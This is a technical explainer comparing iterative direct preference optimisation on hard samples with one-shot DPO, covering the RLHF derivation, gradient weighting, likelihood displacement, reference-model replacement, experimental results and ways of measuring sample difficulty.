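# Iterative direct preference optimisation on hard samples: how it differs from one-shot preference tuning and what the evidence shows

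## What are RLHF and one-shot direct preference optimisation?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or a model has judged better. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler way to pursue the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score well with another model trained to rate their quality. In a later variant, iterative DPO on hard samples, developers run DPO several times. Before each run, they collect new answers from the latest model and build the training data mainly from prompts on which it still fails.

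Iterative direct preference optimisation (DPO) on hard samples can differ from one-shot DPO in three ways at once: it repeats the training, it selects for difficulty, and some versions also change the loss function. Separating the effects of these changes requires understanding one-shot DPO, which is easiest to understand as a shortcut version of RLHF.

### The RLHF pipeline

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer $y$ gives the probability of the whole answer to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y|x)$. The $\pi$ stands for *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained.

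A model that has only been pre-trained on web text predicts how text continues, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) closed much of that gap for OpenAI's GPT-3 in three stages, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. About 40 contractors wrote the answers, and the SFT data covered some 13,000 prompts.

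In the second stage labellers compared answers instead of writing them. They ranked between four and nine sampled answers to each prompt, and every ranking breaks down into *preference pairs*: a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). On these pairs the researchers fitted a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

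$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two answers have equal rewards, the labeller is equally likely to pick either, and if the first answer's reward is higher by 2, the labeller picks it 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. The labels are noisy. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

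The third stage trains the policy against the reward model. Its aim is the RLHF objective, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from a reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

The *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, and a larger $\beta$ penalises that movement more heavily. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to that in its training pairs. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this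 way to those of the original GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters.

### PPO and GRPO

Because an answer is a string of discrete tokens, developers can't directly differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's weights. They use reinforcement learning instead. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected. The difference between an answer's score and the expected score is its *advantage*. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO estimates the expected score with a separate value model. It also clips each update, which removes any further gain from moving a token's probability more than a set fraction (usually 20%) away from its value under the policy that produced the sample. A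 drawback of PPO is that it needs four models, according to the chapter *Reinforcement Learning* in Lambert's book on RLHF: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the value model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ answers, and the group supplies its own expectation:

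$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a verifier (a program or model that marks answers right or wrong) gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two out of eight answers are right. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the eight answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, apart from any effect of the divergence penalty.

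Such groups are common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 58.77% of the 16,882 steps of a GRPO run on competition mathematics with eight answers per prompt, and the share rose during training. Hard prompts often produce them. If 10% of a policy's sampled answers to a prompt are correct, a group of eight will contain no right answer 43% of the time; at 1%, the figure is 92%. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts with at least one right and one wrong answer. This filter was the last of several changes added to the system, and it raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of them.

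### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, and that the solution makes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning unnecessary. Take a single prompt and define a new distribution that reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

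Rearranging the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*]$. The first term does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

As it stands this is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the same equation, solved for the reward, reads

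$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term is identical for both answers and cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice in terms of the policy alone. Putting the trainable policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the probability of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

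$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward-model loss from the second stage of RLHF, with the reward replaced by the *implicit reward* $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$, where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The implicit reward is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for answers that training has made less likely.

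The derivation shows that RLHF and DPO share an optimum if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can represent any distribution, but it does not show that they behave alike during training. RLHF scores answers that the policy has just produced, whereas DPO trains only on the answers in its dataset. This difference did not seem to hurt DPO in the first experiments. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, Rafailov and colleagues' DPO model beat the human-written summary about 61% of the time and their PPO model 57%. The largest models they trained had six billion parameters.

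### What the gradient does

Write $u = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$ for the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-u)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w|x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l|x)\big)\Big]$$

The inner bracket pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, and the factor $\sigma(-u)$ scales this push. The following numbers are for a single pair with $\beta = 0.1$, Rafailov and colleagues' default.

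| Log-ratio of chosen minus log-ratio of rejected | $u$ | Loss | Weight $\sigma(-u)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | +2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −20 | −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

A difference of 20 over a 200-token answer averages only 0.1 per token. A pair that the policy ranks wrongly by that margin gets about seven times the gradient weight of one that it ranks correctly by the same margin. Plain DPO therefore already concentrates on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, even without hard-data selection.

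This weighting emphasises wrongly ranked pairs only to a limited extent. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so at the first step $u$ is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, whatever its difficulty. The weight can never exceed 1, so a pair that the policy keeps getting wrong can at most double its initial weight, while the weights of pairs it has learned fall towards zero. Pairs are also judged relative to the reference model, so $u$ can be positive even when the policy still finds the rejected answer more probable than the chosen one, provided the chosen answer has become more probable relative to the rejected one since training began.

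Some weighting seems necessary. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss that raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without weighting, and the resulting model answered summarisation prompts by repeating the word "when". It is less clear whether giving an error extra weight corrects it, since *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that DPO rarely turns a wrong ranking into a right one.

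### How the chosen answer can become less likely

The loss depends on the two answers only through the difference $u$. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 10 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.13. It falls by the same amount if the log-probability of the chosen answer drops by 10 and that of the rejected answer drops by 30. In the second case, the policy has become less likely to give the chosen answer, and the probability has moved to some third answer that isn't in the data.

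Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and reproduced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. This was harmless because the probability moved to spelling variants of "yes". But when they trained the model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the tokens that gained probability included "No" and "Never". In their explanation, the update follows the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two answers, so whatever the answers have in common cancels, and what remains can raise the probability of tokens with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

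The effect also appears at full scale. In the same work, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests instead cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers, which are one kind of hard pair, prevented the drop. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihood of chosen answers falls on test data as well as on training examples.

DPO is better understood as learning from the contrast between two answers than as imitating the chosen one. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), DPO improved an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on reasoning even when both answers in every pair were wrong. The best and worst mixtures of right and wrong answers differed by only 1.1 points.

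### What one-shot training fixes in advance

*One-shot DPO* runs this procedure once on a fixed set of preference pairs. The prompts, both answers to each prompt and the reference model are all chosen before training starts. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes a practical advantage of DPO, which is that it generates no new answers during fine-tuning and so spares the developer much of PPO's work. But nothing in the DPO loss requires this. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that DPO can also train on new answers if a judge is available to compare them, as iterative DPO does.

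The answers in a fixed dataset can come from the model being trained or from another source. In Rafailov and colleagues' outline, the reference model generates them, so the policy begins by learning from its own samples. Their experiments followed this only for film reviews, where they sampled from their own SFT model. The summarisation pairs came from a different, similarly trained model, and the dialogue pairs came from an unknown one. For dialogue, they first fine-tuned a model on the chosen answers and used it as the reference, to narrow the mismatch between the reference and the model that had produced the data.

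Many later datasets consist entirely of samples from models other than the one being trained. For example, 125,000 of the DPO pairs for the open model Olmo 3 take the chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), justifies this pairing on the grounds that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either.

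Training on a model's own samples can still have an advantage. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual training, ran the same DPO pipeline on EuroLLM-9B twice, once with the model's own answers and once with answers from another model, aya-3B. The first run beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings, while the second gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. *CroCo* attributes the gap to the source of the answers, but aya-3B is a smaller model, so weaker answers may explain part of it.

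Answers sampled from the model itself also become outdated during training. Gao and colleagues use a strict definition, calling data *on-policy* only if the policy produced them at the current training step, so answers from the starting model become *off-policy* as soon as training changes it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses the term more loosely and includes answers from a recent checkpoint. Under either definition, the policy drifts away from its data in a long one-shot run, and by the end training may be lowering the probability of mistakes that the policy no longer makes.

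## What changes when DPO is repeated in rounds?

Iterative DPO replaces outdated answers with new ones from the latest policy. In *untargeted rounds*, developers choose prompts without regard to difficulty, so any advantage over one-shot DPO must come from the repetition or from another change made along with it, such as a new loss or a separate reward model.

### The untargeted loop

One round has five steps:

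1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score the answers with a reward model or a verifier.
4. Pair the best answer to each prompt with the worst, and drop prompts whose answers all score the same.
5. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO. For the next round, either make the new policy the reference model or keep the old reference.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published an open recipe for this loop in *RLHF Workflow*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on instructions and then ran three rounds on 20,000 prompts each. The policy gave eight answers to every prompt (16, according to one passage), half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7 to increase variety. Each round trained on all the pairs collected so far, with the SFT model as the reference. Training continued from the previous round's policy, whereas earlier projects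 had restarted every round from the SFT model. This change halved the training time without hurting performance.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark on which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with a baseline answer. After correction for answer length, the SFT model won 10.2% of comparisons, a one-shot DPO model 22.5% and the iterative model 31.3%. These results do not isolate the effect of repeating DPO, because the iterative model also learned from its own answers and from a reward model trained on a broad mixture of preference data. The gain was also specific to chat. On six academic tests, the scores of the one-shot and iterative models differed by at most 1.4 points.

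Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, applied the loop to reasoning, where earlier iterative methods had brought little improvement. They used Llama-2-70B-Chat and about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. For each problem they sampled 30 solutions and formed ten pairs, each with one solution that reached the right final answer and one that did not. The new policy became the reference after every round. They also added a term to the loss that favours a higher probability for the chosen answer:

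$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen answer, and $\alpha$, set to 1 in the experiments, controls the strength of the term. The term counters likelihood displacement. In these experiments, plain DPO made the chosen solutions less probable, while DPO with the term made them more probable.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Change |
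|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-2-70B-Chat) | 55.6% | |
| One round, plain DPO loss | 61.8% | +6.2 |
| One round, added likelihood term | 73.1% | +11.3 |
| Two rounds, added term | 78.0% | +4.9 |
| Three rounds, added term | 81.1% | +3.1 |
| Four rounds, added term | 81.6% | +0.5 |

Adding the extra term to the DPO loss raised the score by 11.3 points, more than the 8.5 points gained over the three later rounds combined. These results include no multi-round run with the plain DPO loss, so it is unclear how much the rounds would have added without the extra term.

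Even this loop partly accounted for difficulty. If the policy solved a problem in all 30 samples, there was no wrong solution to reject, so the problem dropped out of that round. Problems that the policy never solved stayed in, because Pang and colleagues added the human-written solution to the set of right answers. In the third and fourth rounds, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, hoping to get enough wrong solutions.

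### Why new samples matter

A fixed dataset can miss an error. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) proves this in a simplified setting to support its method, which uses tree search to compare individual reasoning steps. In the proof, a prompt has one best answer and $n$ worse ones. In each of $M$ rounds, a sampler draws two different answers, a judge labels the better one, and training brings the loss on every pair to zero.

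Suppose the sampler gives a certain bad answer a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, while the policy at some point gives it a probability of at least $c$. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that after $M$ rounds, with probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon M$, some policy fits all the pairs perfectly and still gives the best answer a probability of at most $1 - c$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 50 rounds, such a policy exists with probability at least 90%. This is because the bad answer probably never appears in a pair, so nothing in the data lowers its probability.

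Theorem 3.2 covers the case in which answers are always sampled from the latest policy. A loss of zero requires rejected answers to have zero probability, so the policy cannot produce them again, and each round eliminates another bad answer. After more than $n + 1$ rounds, only the best answer remains.

These theorems show only what can happen. A loss of zero requires an infinite margin between the two answers, and the loss Xie and colleagues used in training cannot reach zero because it allows for some wrong labels. A real prompt also has too many possible wrong answers for a policy to eliminate one at a time, so the policy has to generalise from one error to similar ones. That generalisation could also let training on a fixed dataset correct errors the dataset does not contain.

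Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, calculated how far a policy falls short when its training data lacks some answers. They studied a weighted form of SFT that has the same RLHF objective as DPO. If $S$ is the set of stored answers to a prompt and $\pi^*(S|x)$ is the probability that the optimal policy gives one of them, the best policy restricted to $S$ falls short of the optimum by exactly $\beta \log(1/\pi^*(S|x))$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a probability of 10%, the shortfall is 0.23, on a scale where a right answer might earn a reward of 1. More epochs on the same answers cannot reduce it. Finding a right answer to a prompt with pass rate $p$ takes on the order of $1/p$ samples, so if one round raises the pass rate from 1% to 10%, the next needs about a tenth as many.

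*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) derives a similar advantage for DPO itself. With a fixed sampler, the error bound is proportional to $C/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $C$ is larger when the starting policy covers good answers poorly. With new samples in each round, one part of the bound shrinks with $n$ without the factor $C$, and the other shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Both methods need roughly $C$ samples before they can learn, so iterative DPO still has to find some good answers at the start.

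Training on a model's own answers can help even in a single round. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for one round on 60,000 pairs, changing the source of the answers but keeping the same prompts and ranking model. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.8% with answers from other models and 23.7% with the model's own. Paired answers were also more alike when both came from the model itself (similarity score 0.86 against 0.64), and Shen and colleagues expect this to make them harder to rank accurately.

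### The ideal case: T rounds equal one round with β divided by T

Suppose that every round reaches the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, that the reward $r$ stays the same, and that each new policy becomes the next reference. The first round then turns the original policy $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$. The second applies the same factor to $\pi_1$, which gives $\pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}$. After $T$ rounds the result is

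$$\pi_T(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{T\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) \;=\; \pi_0(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/T}\right)$$

Each round of DPO penalises movement away from the previous round's policy only, so the model can drift further from the original with every round. Running $T$ rounds with the same $\beta$ has the same optimum as running one round with $\beta/T$. For example, three rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ are equivalent to a single round with $\beta \approx 0.033$.

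For example, suppose $\beta = 1$, right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e$, or about 2.7. A policy that starts with a pass rate of 10% reaches 23% after one round, 45% after two and 69% after three.

The same pattern appears in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which solves iterative DPO exactly for a model whose answers are normally distributed numbers. After $t$ rounds, the variance of the answers and the distance between the average answer and the best answer are both $\beta/(\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2)$ times their initial values, where $\sigma_0^2$ is the initial variance. With $\sigma_0^2 = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, both fall to half their initial values after one round and a quarter after three. The answers become less varied with every round, even when the reward is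 perfect.

If developers keep the original reference, as Dong and colleagues did, the optimum is $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$ in every round, whereas replacing the reference moves it. If the first round reached this fixed optimum, later rounds would change nothing. In practice one round falls short, and new samples help the policy get closer.

Replacing the reference model each round also multiplies any error in the reward. If the reward model returns $r + e$ instead of $r$, the exponent after $T$ rounds is $T(r+e)/\beta$. The error stays the same size relative to the true reward, but both grow relative to the original policy, which would limit the error if it remained the reference. Suppose the reward model scores a bad answer 0.5 higher than a good one. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of the bad answer against the good one rise by a factor of 1.6 in one round and 4.5 in three. The errors of a fixed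 reward model add up in this way, though they would partly cancel if each round used a new reward model with independent errors. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the same danger, in which noisy preferences shift the policy, which then becomes the next reference and carries the bias into the next round's objective.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, give a convergence proof for this ideal case. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that training uses the true reward, that every round reaches its exact optimum and that the reference is the previous policy. Under these assumptions, they argue, each round brings the policy closer to a target $\pi^*$:

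$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi_k) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{k+1} \| \pi_k)$$

The proof defines $\pi^*$ as proportional to $e^{r}$ but wrongly treats it as the policy with the highest expected reward. If all answers start out equally likely, $\pi_T$ is proportional to $e^{Tr/\beta}$ and has a higher expected reward than $\pi^*$ once $T/\beta$ exceeds 1, which happens in the first round when $\beta = 0.1$. For two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0, that round raises the divergence from 0.11 to 2.11 instead of lowering it. The inequality does hold if $\pi^*$ is a policy that gives only the highest-reward answer. The ideal rounds therefore converge to the highest-reward answer that the original model could produce, however improbable it was at first.

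Convergence also depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption that preferences reflect a reward for each response. This assumption fails if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of rewards can represent these preferences. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that iterative DPO can then cycle between policies. The paper's condition for cycling always holds when each round uses the latest policy as its reference.

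### How replacing the reference resets the gradient weights

One-shot DPO starts with a gradient weight of 0.5 for every pair because the policy is identical to the reference model. Replacing the reference with the current policy at the start of each round resets every weight to 0.5.

Suppose the first round ends with $u$, the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected answer, at +2 for one pair and −2 for another. Their weights are then 0.12 and 0.88. If both pairs appear in the next round with a new reference, both weights start at 0.5, and nothing in the loss shows which pair was hard. The weights separate again during the round, but they reflect only what the policy has learned since the round began. Under the plain DPO loss, developers who want a round to concentrate on hard samples from the start must therefore select them when they build the data.

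Updating the reference also has a benefit, because it keeps $u$ in a moderate range. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which studies models that answer questions about images, points out that $u$ can become very large if the chosen answer was extremely improbable under a fixed reference. The gradient then almost vanishes, with a weight of only 0.002 at $u = 6$.

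Developers can also set the starting policy and the reference separately. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tests whether a model's traits grow stronger over repeated fine-tuning. In one version of its DPO experiments, each cycle restarts from the initial model and uses it as the reference. Neither a "lucky" persona nor misanthropy grew stronger over those cycles.

| Arrangement | Round starts from | Reference | Weights at the first step | Ideal optimum after $T$ rounds |
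|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reference (Pang and colleagues) | Latest policy | Latest policy | 0.5 for every pair | $\pi_0\, e^{Tr/\beta}$ |
| Keep the reference (Dong and colleagues) | Latest policy | Original model | Different for each pair | $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$ |
| Restart (*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*) | Original model | Original model | 0.5 for every pair | $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$ |

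A different loss can make the initial weights unequal again. In AIPO, Shen and colleagues add a term that depends on $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer under the reference. At the start of a round, a pair's weight becomes $\sigma(\alpha\beta s_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the weight is 0.73 if $s_{\mathrm{ref}} = 20$ and 0.27 if $s_{\mathrm{ref}} = -20$. AIPO thus begins each round by emphasising pairs where the reference already favours the chosen answer, which is the opposite of targeting hard pairs. The aim is to limit the influence of unreliable labels on pairs of very similar answers.

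### What repetition adds on its own

Pang and colleagues tested whether their second round helped only because it added more data. One round on twice as many pairs reached 74.8% on GSM8K, compared with 73.1% for one standard round and 78.0% for two. Extra data therefore accounts for about 1.7 of the 4.9 points gained in the second round, and updating the policy between rounds accounts for the other 3.2.

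Shen and colleagues split a fixed number of preference pairs into different numbers of rounds. More rounds with fewer pairs each gave higher peak scores and steadier training, but also much longer answers. Very small rounds added little, and the researchers settled on 20,000 pairs per round.

Both experiments replaced the reference model every round. In the ideal case, running more rounds is then equivalent to using a smaller $\beta$, so part of the gain could come from a weaker constraint to stay close to the original model rather than from the new samples. A one-shot run with $\beta$ divided by the number of rounds would help to separate the two effects. Pang and colleagues tried $\beta = 0.05$, the one-round equivalent of two rounds at 0.1, and still chose 0.1, which hints that new samples do matter.

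Zhang, Zhou and Cai reported a more controlled comparison in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (September 2026). They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on 4,700 dialogue prompts. A larger reward model, used in place of human judges, labelled the original answer pairs and evaluated the results. One-shot DPO trained on those pairs directly. The iterative version first fitted a separate preference model to the same pairs, then used it to rank eight new answers per prompt. Each of the three rounds covered a third of the prompts, so both methods used the same prompts overall.

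The table shows the average of two win rates, one against the starting model's answers and one against the dataset's preferred answers. For the last two columns, the researchers randomly flipped a share of the preference labels.

| Method | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot DPO | 63.26% | 49.13% | 37.62% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.24% | 40.85% | 19.34% |
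| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.84% | 44.15% | 12.80% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.69% | 54.40% | 11.33% |
| One-shot DPO with soft labels | 67.95% | 59.60% | 39.89% |

With clean labels, the iterative version beat one-shot DPO by 9.4 points, but it pulled ahead only in the third round and took almost three times as long to train (2.67 hours against 0.92). Part of its advantage came from the separate preference model, which Zhang and colleagues tested with the method in the last row. That method uses the preference model's probabilities as soft labels for the original pairs and generates no new answers, yet it closed about half the gap. When a study compares one-shot DPO with a loop that contains a separate reward model, gains attributed to repetition may therefore come from better labels.

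Iterative DPO still beat one-shot DPO when 30% of the labels were wrong. When 45% were wrong, the labels were barely better than chance and each round made the policy worse, consistent with the errors of a fixed preference model building up. These results come from one small model and one dataset, with preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model by design.

### How common is multi-round training in late 2026?

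Training in rounds is now standard, but DPO is only one way to do it. In the November 2026 talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) described modern post-training as many rounds in which the model generates new answers, a reward model or another language model scores them, and developers train with DPO, PPO or rejection sampling, which imitates only the best answers. According to Lambert, large-scale reinforcement learning became the main part of these recipes in 2025, and in 2026 developers began to train many specialist models and merge them into one. The talk also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning take up 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing power in the last quarter of 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. It is unclear how many developers still use DPO for some of their rounds.

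## What counts as a hard sample, and how is it measured?

Researchers use "hard" to describe prompts, preference pairs and rejected answers. A *hard prompt* is one on which the current policy has a low pass rate (the share of its sampled answers that are correct) or a low average reward. A *hard pair* is a preference pair that the policy ranks wrongly, or whose two answers are close in quality. A *hard negative* is a rejected answer that is wrong but looks nearly right.

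Collecting hard negatives in rounds is older than DPO. In document retrieval, developers commonly train a search model, use it to find irrelevant documents that it ranks highly, and train a new model against those, repeating the process until performance stops improving (Lewis, Oğuz and colleagues, 2021, *Boosted Dense Retriever*).

### How the three meanings come apart

Suppose a small model correctly answers 408 to "What is 17 × 24?" in only one of eight samples, which makes the prompt hard for that model. If developers pair the correct answer with a sample that just repeats the question, the pair is still easy because the two responses differ so much in quality.

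A larger model gets the same question right in seven of eight samples, so the prompt is easy for it. In its one failure, it calculates 17 × 20 = 340, then takes 17 × 4 to be 58 instead of 68 and answers 398. This is a hard negative because only a few tokens separate it from a correct solution. Paired with a correct solution, it makes an easy pair if difficulty is measured by the gap in verifier scores, since 1 and 0 are as far apart as possible. It may still make a hard pair if difficulty is measured by the policy's probabilities, since the policy may assign the two answers almost equal probability. Two correct solutions, one slightly clearer than the other, can also form a hard pair, though neither is a hard negative.

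A prompt can be hard for a model even when its preference pair is easy. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model with the DPO loss to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly but could not produce a single correct route, so almost every pair was easy even though every prompt was as hard as possible. A finding that hard pairs help or harm training therefore does not automatically apply to hard prompts.

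### The main measures

The table lists the common measures of difficulty. In the formulas, $r$ is a score from a reward model, and $u$ is again the gap in implicit reward between the two answers.

| Measure | Applies to | Definition | Harder when | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Prompts | $c/K$, for $c$ right answers in $K$ samples | Lower | $K$ answers per prompt, plus a verifier |
| Mean reward | Prompts | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} r(x,y_i)$ over $K$ samples | Lower | $K$ answers and $K$ reward-model scores per prompt |
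| Outside label | Prompts | Difficulty score from another model | Higher | One rating per prompt |
| Reward gap | Pairs | $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ | Smaller | Two scores per pair, or nothing if the dataset includes ratings |
| Implicit reward margin | Pairs | $u = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$ | Smaller or negative | Policy and reference each process both answers |
| Validation loss | Pairs | $-\log\sigma(u)$ under a model that did not train on the pair | Higher | Several extra DPO runs |
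| Learned step | Pairs | Training step after which $u$ stays above a threshold | Later | A check of every pair after every update |

None of these measures is specific to hard negatives. The closest is the distance between the vectors that represent the two answers, which *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions as another possible measure of pair difficulty.

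### Pass rate and its sampling error

Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts*, estimate each mathematics problem's pass rate from eight sampled answers, and break ties by the number of reasoning steps and then by length. Problems with at least one right and one wrong answer form the *solvable range*, and only these can supply a preference pair from the policy's own samples. Testing all 400,000 problems in their pool would take 3.2 million answers per round, so they test about 1% of them.

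Eight samples give only a rough estimate of a prompt's pass rate. A prompt with a true pass rate of 10% gets no right answers in eight samples 43% of the time, as in a GRPO group of eight. A score of zero out of eight is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any true pass rate up to 31%.

Suppose a pool contains 200 problems that the policy can never solve and 300 hard problems that it solves 10% of the time. With eight samples per problem, all 200 impossible problems and about 129 of the hard ones will have no right answer. A filter that removes every problem with no right answer would therefore discard 43% of the hard problems, and these would make up about two in five of the problems it removes. For a 95% chance of at least one right answer, a problem needs 29 samples at a pass rate of 10%, and 299 at 1%.

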